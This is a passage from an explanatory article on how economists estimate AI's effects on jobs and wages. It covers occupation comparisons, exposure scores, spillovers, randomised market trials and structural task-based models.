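The Canadian evidence is also mixed. Economists at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people's chances of finding work had declined in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while people continued to leave or lose jobs at about the same rate in both groups. They date the rise in unemployment risk from 2019, so some of it may predate generative AI. A Statistics Canada report cited in Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* shows a large fall in hiring for jobs that involve a lot of coding.

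The gap is clearer in France. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. A stable headcount is reassuring about layoffs, but there can still be fewer openings if existing staff leave less often. This has happened in the American payroll data, where both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022. Like the Canadian figures, the French ones don't show how much young people in less exposed jobs gained or lost because of AI. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French finance ministry, concludes that empirical studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and adoption by firms remains modest.

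### How much the exposure score matters

Even the gap between groups depends on how researchers score exposure. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) ran the same difference-in-differences regression ten times on 13.1 million survey responses from American workers between 2015 and 2024. They changed only the source of the exposure scores, which came from records of how people use Claude and Microsoft Copilot. Higher exposure was associated with lower employment after 2022 in all ten versions, but the largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest. The estimated drop in employment for each standard deviation of exposure was 0.12 percentage points with the earliest release of data from Claude's consumer product and 0.22 with the latest.

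Yin and Ogut trace the differences to who uses each product. Computer and mathematical jobs make up 3.4% of US employment but account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business conversations. A score based on these conversations therefore partly measures which occupations have adopted Claude. When Yin and Ogut built Anthropic's combined measure from consumer conversations, they estimated a negative effect on employment. They estimated a positive effect when they used business conversations, but those estimates were not statistically significant, which weakens the contrast.

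Reweighting the scores to match the occupations of the whole workforce shrank the estimate based on Anthropic's measure by 93%, to almost nothing, and the one based on Copilot by 42%. Part of this drop may come from the reweighting itself, because the new score may partly measure an occupation's size. The most exposed occupations changed from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large occupations.

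Scores that don't use conversation data have a related problem. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes research in which a language model rated the tasks and the results varied substantially with the model used. The finding about young workers seems to depend less on the choice of measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other exposure measures, and each time employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 10–13% in the most exposed fifth and grew in the least exposed fifths.

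### The case for comparison designs

Researchers still use comparisons despite these criticisms because the simplest alternative, a before-and-after study, is usually worse. A comparison filters out the shocks that both groups share, and researchers can check one at a time for shocks that hit one group harder. For instance, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers changed only from 17.9 to 17.8 points.

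The details of a comparison can also suggest that AI is the cause. Employment of young workers has fallen in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where they mostly work on tasks with it. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. Chandar, who co-wrote the study, had expected to find little effect and says this result shifted his beliefs.

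Some decisions depend on the gap between groups rather than on AI's effect on total employment. A government with a fixed retraining budget needs to know which workers are falling behind, and a student choosing between accounting and nursing needs to know how their prospects compare. Double counting can still exaggerate how many people need help, but it is less likely to point to the wrong occupations.

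Comparisons are also only slightly wrong when AI's effects are small. Suppose AI eliminates 2% of jobs in occupations that employ a fifth of the workforce, and everyone who loses a job finds one in the other occupations. Employment there grows by 0.5%, so a study would report a loss of about 2.5% in the exposed occupations instead of 2%. Applied to the whole workforce, that implies a loss of 0.5% of all jobs when the true loss is zero. This error is tolerable for most purposes, but it grows with AI's effect and with the exposed group's share of employment. Among young workers, where the exposed group was larger, moving five people out of every hundred raised employment in the less exposed group by 12%.

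Chandar argued in October 2025 that AI's effect on total employment was probably still small. Much of his evidence comes from comparisons, including the Danish study and several that used US household surveys and found little change in exposed jobs. If the belief that AI's total effect is small rests mainly on comparisons like these, using it to justify trusting other comparisons would be circular. Continued employment growth is separate evidence that makes a very large job loss unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

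Chandar suggests testing whether AI causes the gaps by having an AI company offer randomly chosen firms a discount on subscriptions and follow their hiring for months or years. This would solve the problem that firms choose whether to adopt AI, but would not account for spillovers between firms.

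## Comparing whole regions, industries and markets

One remedy for spillovers is to compare larger units, such as whole cities, so that more of the people who affect one another are in the same unit. If a displaced copywriter takes a café job in the same city, a comparison of copywriters with café workers counts that person twice, as a job lost in one group and a job gained in the other. Comparing the whole city with another avoids this double counting because the city's total employment hasn't changed.

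### Choosing the unit

Suppose two cities each have 100 office workers and 100 café workers, and AI arrives only in the first. Ten office workers there lose their jobs. Six find café work in the same city, two find jobs in the second city, and two stay out of work, so national employment falls by two.

| Comparison | Changes in employment | Implied job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers with café workers in the first city | −10% and +6% | 16 |
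| First city with second city | −2% and +1% | 6 |
| Actual national change | | 2 |

Comparing cities removes most of the error. The remaining error comes from the two workers who crossed the border, because the first city lost two jobs and the second gained two.

The drawback of larger units is that there are fewer of them and they resemble one another more. Every city has both programmers and cooks, so cities differ in average exposure much less than occupations do. *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) measures AI adoption as the share of firms using a technology such as machine learning, averaged over five technologies. The share is about 6% in data processing, the leading industry. Across the 722 US commuting zones, the paper's estimates imply that adoption has a standard deviation of only about 0.13 percentage points, or 1.3 firms in every thousand. When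 units differ so little in exposure, even a modest difference in something else can distort the result.

The best unit to compare depends on which spillover matters most. Comparing whole industries captures customers who switch between rival firms, but misses workers who leave for another industry. Comparing regions captures those workers if they stay nearby, but misses customers who switch to a firm elsewhere in the country. Makridis and Johnston compared single industries within single states, which are small enough units to miss both kinds of movement.

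### Randomising in two steps

A trial can measure spillovers directly if researchers randomise twice. They first find a set of separate markets and randomly decide what share of people to treat in each, including none at all in some. Within each market, they then randomly choose which people to treat, up to that share. This gives them three useful comparisons:

- Treated and untreated people in the same market differ by the usual gap.
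- Untreated people in partly treated markets differ from people in untouched markets by the spillover.
- Fully treated markets differ from untouched ones by the scale effect.

The untouched markets are the distant comparison group that Minton and Mulligan's method needs. Places where many people adopt something usually differ in other ways from places where few do, which weakens ordinary comparisons between markets. Random assignment also deals with this problem.

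Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used this design in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects* to study job-placement help in France. Private agencies gave intensive support to graduates under 30 who had been out of work for at least six months or for most of the past year and a half. The researchers sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered the help, either 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which job seekers would get the offer.

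The table shows the effect on having a long-term job eight months later, among people who weren't already employed at the start.

| Comparison | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Offered help, compared with others in the same area | +2.5 |
| Not offered help, compared with people in untouched areas | −2.1 |
| Offered help, compared with people in untouched areas | +0.4 |

An ordinary trial would have shown the gain of 2.5 points. Most of that gain came from the comparison group doing worse, apparently because people with extra help took jobs that others would have found. The comparison group's estimated loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level, and the remaining gain of 0.4 points isn't distinguishable from zero.

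About 43% of these job seekers took up the offer, so Crépon and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who did. For every 1,000 participants, 36 found a long-term job because of the programme. But the same areas had about 2,300 untreated job seekers for every 1,000 participants, and each was 2.1 percentage points less likely to find a long-term job, which comes to 48 lost jobs. That leaves a net loss of 12 jobs, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero. Ignoring displacement would have given a gain of 57. The participants' advantage had also disappeared within a year.

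The displacement was concentrated in weak labour markets, where many people were competing for few vacancies. It was clear only among men, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Despite its size, the trial couldn't show whether displacement grew with the share of people treated. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of the young job seekers looking for the same kinds of work, so raising the share of them offered help from 25% to 75% changed the treated share of the market by less than 10 percentage points. The researchers also had no data on the other 81%, who may also have lost jobs to participants. Even comparing areas where all eligible graduates were offered help with areas where none were leaves out any such losses.

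### Cash transfers in Kenya

Spillovers can also help the comparison group. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied 653 villages in western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. The researchers divided the villages into 68 groups. They randomly assigned 33 groups to have two-thirds of their villages receive transfers and the other 35 to have one-third. They also chose the villages within each group at random, and every eligible household in a chosen village received the money. At the programme's peak, the transfers equalled over 15% of a year's output in the treated villages.

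About 18 months after the transfers began, recipients were spending $339 a year more than they would have without the programme, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Households that had received nothing were spending $335 more, an increase of 13%. The money had raised spending throughout the area, but a comparison of the two groups would have suggested that it did almost nothing. Recipients spent much of the money at local businesses, which paid more in wages, partly to people in households that hadn't received transfers. Each dollar transferred raised local output by about $2.50, while prices rose by only 0.1% on average.

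Prices may have barely moved because local businesses had spare capacity, though Egger and colleagues call this explanation speculative. The average non-farm business served 1.9 customers an hour, so it could sell more without hiring or investing much. If this explanation is right, the same transfers could raise prices much more in a place where shops and workers were already busy.

The study shows how easily researchers can choose too small a unit. Comparing treated with untreated villages gives a $294 increase in recipients' spending, about 13% below the full estimate, because money also reached the untreated villages. The average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages. Egger and colleagues therefore measured how much money arrived at different distances from each household and found that most effects came from within two kilometres. But if the transfers had raised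 spending equally throughout the study area, this method would have missed that increase.

### What an AI version would need

Chandar proposes a trial in which an AI company offers a discount to randomly chosen firms. This could become a two-step trial if the company also varied the share of firms offered the discount from city to city. The researchers would need many cities with fairly separate job markets, and data on all the people and firms in them, including people without jobs and firms without the discount. The trial would also need to run long enough for firms to change their hiring.

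The main difficulty is creating a large enough difference in AI use between cities. Suppose half of all workers already use AI, and a free subscription raises use by 20 percentage points among those offered it. Offering it to everyone in a city would increase use from 50% to 70%. If 25% of workers got the offer in one city and 75% in another, AI use would differ by only 10 points, about the same as the difference that proved too small in France. The trial would also measure the effect of somewhat more AI use rather than the effect of AI compared with none.

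Free AI tools make these comparisons harder because they also reach the comparison group. Crépon and colleagues had a similar problem in their French trial in July 2008, when the government launched a better-paid programme for private agencies. The agencies began enrolling people from the comparison group, especially in areas where they already had offices for the trial. The researchers left the affected groups of job seekers out of their analysis. Researchers studying AI can't do the same once free chatbots have reached every city. They would probably do best to study an expensive or specialised product whose developer can still restrict access, though the result might not apply to general chatbots.

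### From local to national effects of robots

To study technologies already in wide use, researchers usually compare regions with different mixes of industries, a method Autor and colleagues used to study Chinese imports. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) applies it to industrial robots in US commuting zones from 1990 to 2007.

The 2020 version of *Robots and Jobs* estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowers a commuting zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. The estimated national declines are about half as large, at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%. In the missing-intercept notation, the employment slope $b$ is −0.39 and the common effect $c$ is about +0.19.

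The regional data provide the local decline but not the national one, which comes from a model of trade between zones. When a zone adopts robots, its goods become cheaper. Buyers elsewhere have more money for other things, including local services, which creates jobs where they live. The adopting zone also takes orders from zones that make similar goods, which destroys jobs there. In the model, the gains to other zones outweigh the losses, so the national decline is smaller than the local one.

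The balance depends partly on two assumptions that Huang's later model shares. The first is that a 1% cut in the relative price of a zone's goods raises their relative sales by about 5%. If buyers switched more readily, the adopting zone would take more work from other zones, and the same local estimate would imply a worse national result. The second is that industries selling to the rest of the country account for 18% of employment, which is manufacturing's share, and that all other jobs serve local customers. This made sense for robots, but AI also affects services such as accounting and advertising, which firms can sell anywhere.

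The 2017 version put the decline in employment at 0.18 to 0.34 points. NBER's summary of that version, *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market* (2017), reports that the researchers caution that net effects on the labour market are hard to measure.

### AI in US regions

Huang applies the same approach to AI between 2010 and 2021, before chatbots were widespread. A zone's exposure depends on its mix of industries and how many firms in each industry had adopted AI. Local firms might adopt AI because business is booming, and the boom would hide job losses caused by AI. To avoid this, Huang predicts each zone's exposure from its industries in 1990 and from AI adoption in the European Union, neither of which should reflect a recent local boom.

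In zones with exposure one standard deviation higher, the employment-to-population ratio fell 0.98 points more and wages did 2.3% worse. The losses were mainly in manufacturing and low-skill services, and among workers in middle-skill occupations. The wage estimate is less certain, and isn't statistically significant when Huang uses hourly instead of annual pay.

Huang then builds a model of all the zones and chooses its parameters to reproduce these local estimates exactly. The table shows both the local and national results as the effect of one more AI-adopting firm per thousand.

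| Effect | Employment-to-population ratio | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Local, relative to other zones | −0.75 points | −1.8% |
| National, main version | +0.14 points | +1.0% |
| National, range for different cost savings | −0.20 to +0.15 points | −0.8% to +1.0% |

The sign changes in the main version because AI raises output and profits nationally, and people everywhere spend some of that income on services and other work that AI can't do. A regional comparison can't detect this gain because all zones share it. Huang's model assumes that goods cross the country at no cost, that capital moves freely and that workers never leave their zone, so it excludes the migration that distorted the comparison of two cities above.

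Whether the national effect is positive or negative depends on how much money AI saves when it replaces workers. The regional comparison does not directly measure these savings. The main version assumes they are 27%, based on two experiments with generative AI, although the regional data cover earlier technologies. With much smaller savings, AI still replaces workers but adds too little income to create enough other jobs, so national employment falls.

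The estimates are also implausibly large. In the main version, one more adopting firm per thousand raises national output by 5.45% and income from capital and profits by almost 30%. If adoption had risen by one percentage point, or ten firms per thousand, simple scaling would imply that AI had raised output by more than half. US output actually grew by less than a third between 2010 and 2021, from all causes.

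The local estimate is probably too large. A zone's exposure depends on its industries, so the estimate may also capture other changes that affected those industries after 2010. Huang accounts for robots and Chinese imports, gets similar results when the data end in 2019, and finds no link between later AI exposure and employment changes from 1980 to 2010. But the check on earlier decades can't rule out a shock that began after 2010. The model has to match the local estimate, so any error in that estimate also affects the national result.

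Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, also find that AI reduced employment in more exposed commuting zones, using data from 2000 to 2020. They measure adoption by the growth of occupations that need AI-related software skills, so the negative local result is less likely to depend on Huang's measure. However, both studies compare the same 722 zones and rely on differences in those zones' industries.

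Bonfiglioli and colleagues describe their results as "negative aggregate effects" of AI. The results are aggregate in that they cover all employment in a zone, including people who changed occupation. But they come from comparing zones, and the accompanying model leaves out changes in national prices and incomes, so the results don't show that AI reduced employment across the country.

### Effects that every region shares

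Regional comparisons work best for spillovers that stay local. If laid-off office workers spend less at nearby restaurants or compete for jobs there, the city's total employment reflects both effects. Such local spillovers were probably a large part of the effect of factory closures, because workers tended to look for new jobs nearby.

AI affects regions through markets much wider than the regions themselves. A chatbot subscription costs about the same in Ohio as in Texas, and a better model becomes available in both on the same day. A company with offices in many cities may freeze hiring in all of them, including cities where little of the work is exposed to AI. An advertising agency that uses AI can win clients from agencies across the country, so some of the jobs displaced as a result will be in the comparison regions.

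Capital markets are even wider, since interest rates change for every region at once and profits from AI go to shareholders wherever they live. In the two-city example, suppose the central bank responds to AI by cutting interest rates, and each city gains one job. National employment then returns to its original level, but the gap between the cities is still three percentage points, so comparing them would imply a loss of six jobs.

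The Kenyan study avoided this problem because the transfers were worth less than 0.1% of the country's output, too little to affect the central bank or the exchange rate. For the same reason, its estimate of $2.50 per dollar may not apply to a nationwide programme. A trial of AI in a few dozen small cities would have the same limitation. It could measure what AI does to a city, but it would barely change interest rates, share prices or the cost of computing. Comparing whole countries would capture a central bank's response, but the countries would still largely share the same prices for AI and capital.

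## Structural models that build up the economy-wide effect

Economists can try to calculate the effects that comparisons between places miss by using a structural model, which is a set of equations for how firms and workers behave. They solve the model once with AI and once without, and the difference between the two solutions is the estimated effect of AI on the whole economy. The method doesn't need a group unaffected by AI, because the no-AI outcome is calculated from the equations.

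Adão and colleagues used equations of this kind to extend regional estimates to the whole country, as did Huang. Most models of AI's future effects start instead from assumptions about which tasks AI can do and how much money it saves on them.

### From tasks to totals

In a task-based model, firms produce goods and services by carrying out many tasks, and either workers or capital can do each one. Capital includes machines, software and the computers that run AI. Firms give each task to whichever is cheaper. If a junior lawyer reviews a contract for $100 and AI can do it for $60, firms switch to AI. Once thousands of firms switch, junior lawyers earn less and computing power costs more. If a lawyer's review then costs $75 and AI's costs $80, some of the work goes back to lawyers.

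The model's solution is the set of wages and prices at which no firm wants to reassign a task and buyers want exactly what firms produce. In the simplest versions, everyone who wants a job has one. Adding up the tasks then gives total output and the average wage. This solution includes the effects that pass through prices.

The economist Daron Acemoglu popularised a shortcut that needs much less calculation. It uses Hulten's theorem, under which a small fall in the cost of a task raises productivity across the economy by the percentage fall times the task's share of total spending. If contract review accounts for 1% of spending and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.1%. The theorem assumes an efficient economy in which doubling all inputs doubles output.

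Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, work through a larger example. Labour receives 60% of income, AI can affect 30% of the work people do, and firms use AI for 40% of that. Each time, it cuts the cost by about 36%, or 0.45 in logarithms. The gain in productivity is then approximately

$$0.6 \times 0.30 \times 0.40 \times 0.45 \approx 0.032,$$

or about 3%. Solving the model exactly gives 2.9%.

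The shortcut is less accurate for large changes because it uses spending shares from before AI. When a task becomes much cheaper and people want only a little more of it, its share of spending shrinks, so further savings on it add less to productivity. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, the shortcut gives a productivity gain of about 15.5%, while their exact formula gives 13.0%. If buyers switched heavily towards the cheaper tasks, the shortcut would understate the gain instead.

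Hulten's theorem also doesn't show who receives the gain. The result is the same whether AI replaces a worker or helps one, as long as the cost falls by the same amount. In the example, wages would rise by about 5% if firms could get as much capital as they wanted at the same price. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital becomes more expensive as demand for it grows, so its owners take much of the gain and wages rise by only about 2%.

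### Three scenarios for 2030

In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues divide US workers into two groups. The cognitive group is the 62% of workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs. The other group includes electricians, cooks and drivers. In their model, AI can do tasks only in the cognitive group.

The elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5, so when one task becomes 10% cheaper relative to another, people buy only about 5% more of it relative to the other. Tasks are therefore mostly complements. For example, cheaper architectural drawings lead to more building, which needs more bricklayers.

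People who lose cognitive jobs have a harder time finding work outside their own group. In normal times, an hour of searching there is only 17% as effective as an hour inside the group. This figure comes from a US household survey covering 2010 to 2019. Among unemployed people who found a job, 19% of cognitive workers and 11% of other workers found it in the other group, so the odds of switching groups were 19 to 81 and 11 to 89. Multiplying the two odds cancels out any difference in how fast the groups hire, and the square root of the product is 0.17. Korinek and colleagues assume that switching becomes harder when many people try it at once.

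Wages also adjust slowly. Each year, cognitive wages move half the remaining distance to the level at which all cognitive workers would have jobs. Until wages reach that level, employers lay people off.

| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
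| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Value of searching outside one's group | 17% | 8% | 4% |

Without AI, GDP in the model grows by 2% a year and unemployment stays at 3.8%. With AI, the results for the start of 2030 are:

| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, relative to the no-AI path | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
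| Average wage, relative to the no-AI path | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is almost a third higher, but labour's share of it has fallen by about a quarter. Total labour income is therefore almost unchanged, and nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. The scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues do not assign them probabilities.

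### What a wage comparison would find in each scenario

With these scenarios, a researcher can test a comparison study against a known answer. Suppose the researcher compares cognitive workers' wages with everyone else's in each economy. Parallel trends holds exactly, because without AI both groups' wages would have grown at the same rate. The only possible source of error is AI's effect on the comparison group.

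| Wages in 2030, relative to the no-AI path | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive workers | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Gap the researcher would report | −0.7% | −5.9% | −34% |

The gap is the ratio of the two wage changes. For the three scenarios it is

$$\frac{1.004}{1.011} - 1 \approx -0.7\%, \qquad \frac{0.997}{1.059} - 1 \approx -5.9\%, \qquad \frac{0.885}{1.336} - 1 \approx -34\%.$$

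In the modest scenario, the researcher would conclude that AI had reduced cognitive workers' pay, when AI had actually raised it slightly. The estimated loss is about twenty times the true loss in the substantial scenario and about three times the true loss in the extreme scenario. The comparison ranks the groups correctly in every scenario, since cognitive workers always do worse than the others.

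The error comes from the rise in other workers' wages, which is the missing intercept in this model. Those wages rise because AI makes cognitive work cheap, which increases demand for the physical work that goes with it, and few people can move quickly into those jobs. Scaling up the gap would make the error worse. In the extreme scenario, multiplying the 34% loss by the cognitive group's 62% share of employment would suggest that AI had reduced the average wage by 21%, when it had raised the average wage by 9.7%.

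Comparing employment would also be misleading. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9% between mid-2026 and 2030, while other employment rises by 4.6%. A researcher who assumed that cognitive employment would also have grown by 4.6% would find a shortfall of 8.5 percentage points, equal to about 5% of all jobs. But the unemployment rate rises by only 0.8 points, because most of the people who leave cognitive work find other jobs. The researcher would have counted these people twice, as a loss in cognitive employment and as a gain in other employment.

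The size of the wage gap is also a poor guide to how much harm AI has done to the exposed group. Korinek and colleagues run the extreme scenario with different assumptions about how quickly cognitive wages adjust:

| Adjustment of cognitive wages | Cognitive wages | Other wages | Gap | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | −42.2% | +70.1% | −66% | 2.6% |
| Half the distance each year | −11.5% | +33.6% | −34% | 17.9% |
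| A tenth of the distance each year | +2.8% | +21.1% | −15% | 24.0% |

The gap is smallest when almost a quarter of cognitive workers are unemployed. In that case, employers cut jobs instead of pay, so a study of people who still have jobs would miss most of the damage.

The supply of capital matters even more for the average wage. In the main version, the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting capital. If it grew by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% below the no-AI path. If firms could get unlimited capital at the old price, the average wage would be 30.1% above that path. Even a perfect measurement of the wage gap between the exposed and unexposed groups wouldn't distinguish these cases. Both groups' wages depend on total output in the same way, so for any given number of workers in each group, total output and the effect of capital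 cancel out of the ratio of their wages.

Different assumptions can turn a gain in total labour income into a loss while barely changing GDP. Korinek and colleagues keep the AI capabilities of the substantial scenario but assume that 90% of AI use replaces workers, no new tasks appear, displaced workers struggle to find other jobs, and capital is scarce. GDP is then 7.2% above the no-AI path instead of 8.3%. Labour income, which had been 1.4% above that path, falls below it by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

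### Why a zero gap doesn't mean a zero effect

Korinek and colleagues model two groups of occupations. With nine, Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, can show what determines the wage gap between any two. They find that it depends on three elasticities:

- The substitution elasticity, $\sigma$, is high when firms can easily replace an occupation's workers with machines.
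- The demand elasticity, $\psi$, is high when customers buy much more of an occupation's output as its price falls.
- The reallocation elasticity, $\kappa$, is high when workers can easily change occupation.

Let $\hat w_o$ be the new wage in occupation $o$ divided by the old one, and $\hat P_o$ the same ratio for the cost of what the occupation produces. In the simplest version of the model, any two occupations $o$ and $n$ satisfy

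$$\ln\frac{\hat w_o}{\hat w_n} = \frac{\sigma - \psi}{\kappa + \sigma - 1}\,\ln\frac{\hat P_o}{\hat P_n}.$$

Suppose AI makes paralegal services 10% cheaper relative to plumbing, with a $\psi$ of 1.34 and a $\kappa$ of 3.6. If $\sigma$ is 2.5, replacement by machines outweighs the growth in demand, and paralegals' wages fall by about 2.4% relative to plumbers'. If $\sigma$ is 0.9, the growth in demand is the larger effect, and their relative wages rise by about 1.3%.

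If $\sigma$ is also 1.34, the two forces cancel and relative wages don't change, but everyone's pay buys more because legal services are cheaper. Comparing paralegals with plumbers would then show no effect, even though the technology had raised real wages in both groups. The wage gap also disappears if workers can change occupation very easily, since nobody would stay in the worse-paid job.

When Carpena and Galle apply the full model to language models, wages rise in every occupation. Scientific technicians gain least, at 3.5%, and mechanics and transport workers gain most, at 4.8%. Comparing only these two groups would make it look as if AI had lowered technicians' wages by about 1.2%. Exposure scores still help predict which occupations gain more. The correlation between an occupation's exposure and its wage change is −0.84, so exposure accounts for about 70% of the variation in wage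 changes. But Carpena and Galle say that estimating how large the gains are requires a general equilibrium model.

The level they find depends on a trial in which access to GPT-4 helped strategy consultants finish tasks 25.1% faster. Carpena and Galle scale this gain for each occupation according to its exposure to AI. If the gain among consultants doesn't carry over to bookkeepers or sales staff, all the wage estimates change.

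Carpena and Galle's extended model also allows for unemployment, and in it AI raises the employment rate by about 2.6%. Employers in the model post more vacancies when workers become more productive, so the employment rate has to rise along with wages. In Korinek and colleagues' model, unemployment has to rise, because they assume that AI pushes people out of cognitive jobs and that these people pass through unemployment on their way to new ones. Both results follow from how the models are built, so neither is evidence about whether AI will create or destroy jobs overall.

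### When AI makes jobs easier to do

Workers can also respond to AI by learning new skills. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, build a model in which people have manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills. Each year they choose an occupation, weighing its pay against what they would learn there. They learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their current ability, and learn less from tasks that are much too hard. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that changing occupation costs a worker the equivalent of 29% of a wage.

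AI can automate a task, make everyone faster at it, or simplify it so that less skilled people can do it well. In the scenario with moderate AI progress, average wages eventually rise by 28%. Helping workers do tasks faster adds 22 percentage points and automation adds 8. Simplification subtracts about 3, because people learn less from easier tasks, but it is also the main reason that inequality falls. The ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24%.

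Simplification can make comparisons of average pay across occupations misleading. Suppose ten engineers earn $50 an hour. AI makes the work easier, so five people who used to earn $25 elsewhere become engineers at $35. Average pay among engineers falls from $50 to $45, although nobody's pay has fallen and five people earn more. In Althoff and Reichardt's results, the occupations that gain the most workers are often the ones where relative wages fall furthest, architecture and engineering among them. Tracking individual workers avoids this mistake, but few exposure studies can do it.

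The economy-wide gain in average wages is much less certain than the fall in inequality. The main version of Althoff and Reichardt's model assumes that every worker uses AI and that learning to use it costs nothing. They then estimate this cost from surveys of who was using AI at work in 2024, and get between 22% and 28% of a worker's output. With the cost included, the average wage gain shrinks from 28% to 0.3%, but the inequality ratio still falls by 15%, more than half of its fall in the main version. They expect adoption to become cheaper over time, so the average wage gain could be well above 0.3%.

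### Building up from a comparison of tasks

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) start with a comparison, then use a model to work out what it implies for employment. They study American public companies up to 2023, so their data mostly predate generative AI. They search about 58 million LinkedIn profiles for employees who describe building AI systems for their employer. They use a language model to extract what each system does, then match it to the job tasks with the most similar descriptions. For example, a system that forecasts fraud at a bank matches some of the work of accountants and auditors.

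They first compare tasks within the same occupation, company and year. When one task is one standard deviation more exposed to the company's AI than another, job advertisements mention the skills for it about 2% less. This is good evidence that AI replaces people in particular tasks, but an occupation can lose tasks to AI without employing fewer people.

In the model, the effect on jobs depends on how widely AI's effects are spread across an occupation's tasks. A customer service chatbot can do a little of everything that a call centre worker does, so the company needs fewer workers. Software that files expense reports takes over one chore and leaves people more time for the rest of their job, which can make them more valuable to the company. Hampole and colleagues therefore measure both an occupation's average exposure and how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks.

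Companies don't adopt AI at random, so the researchers look for differences in adoption that have little to do with how well a company was doing. They use the universities each company has traditionally hired from. If Boston University starts producing more AI graduates than Wharton, AI becomes cheaper to adopt for a bank that usually recruits from Boston University.

A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduces an occupation's share of employment within a company by about 14.5% over five years. The same increase in concentration raises that share by about 7.5%. Companies that adopt AI also grow faster, which creates jobs even in exposed occupations.

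Putting these together, Hampole and colleagues find small net effects. Within companies, employment in highly paid, heavily exposed occupations falls by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed occupations. Once they include company growth, those highly paid occupations slightly increase their share of total employment. Business, financial and engineering occupations still lose almost 2% of their share over five years. Food preparation workers also lose share, even though AI does little of their work, because their employers adopt less AI and grow more slowly.

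These are changes in occupations' shares of employment, which always add up to 100%, so they can't show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. The estimates of company growth also come from comparing companies with others in the same industry. If a bank with AI grew by taking customers from a bank without it, some of the jobs that appear to offset the losses moved from one bank to the other. Hampole and colleagues explain convincingly why strong replacement of tasks can coexist with little change in the mix of jobs, but they don't recover the missing intercept.

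### Old elasticities and missing channels

All of these models rely on evidence from before AI spread. Carpena and Galle use US data from 2000 to 2007, when the main shocks were Chinese imports and earlier technology, to estimate how easily workers change occupation. Althoff and Reichardt use the careers of Americans who were young in 1979. Korinek and colleagues take the elasticity of 0.5 from earlier research on automation and mention that other estimates range from below one to above one.

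That elasticity has a large effect on the missing intercept. In the model used by Korinek and colleagues, the percentage rise in other workers' wages is roughly the percentage rise in output minus the percentage rise in those workers' employment, all divided by the elasticity. If output rises by 8% and their employment by 5%, an elasticity of 0.5 implies a wage rise of 3 divided by 0.5, or 6%. An elasticity of 1 would imply a rise of 3%.

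Evidence from normal times may also be a bad guide to a large shock. The labour market can easily absorb one programmer who becomes an electrician, but a million would need training places and employers willing to take on beginners. Korinek and colleagues account for this by reducing the value of searching outside one's group from 17% to 8% and then 4%. The 8% has some support, since managers and professionals change groups less often than sales and office staff, and their past moves imply a value of about 9%. The 4% is a judgement, because nobody has observed a labour market in which AI displaced a fifth of cognitive workers.

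Althoff and Reichardt test their model against actual moves between occupations. The correlation between predicted and observed moves is 0.56 for 22 broad groups of occupations, but only 0.20 for narrower ones. The model therefore predicts reasonably well which broad field displaced workers will enter, but poorly which occupations within that field will face new competition from them.

They also point out that their 28% wage gain is close to economists' forecasts for 2050, and that the 0.3% gain with adoption costs is closer to forecasts for 2030. This is weak support for either number, because two very different results can each match a forecast for some year.

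A model also can't produce an effect for which it has no equation. Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that laid-off workers spend less and so cause further layoffs, which would reduce employment in both groups. They also assume that robots won't be able to do physical work by 2030. If robots could lay bricks or drive lorries, the 33.6% rise in other workers' wages would probably be smaller and might not happen at all. Althoff and Reichardt's model has no unemployment, so it would show none even if AI eliminated half of all office jobs.

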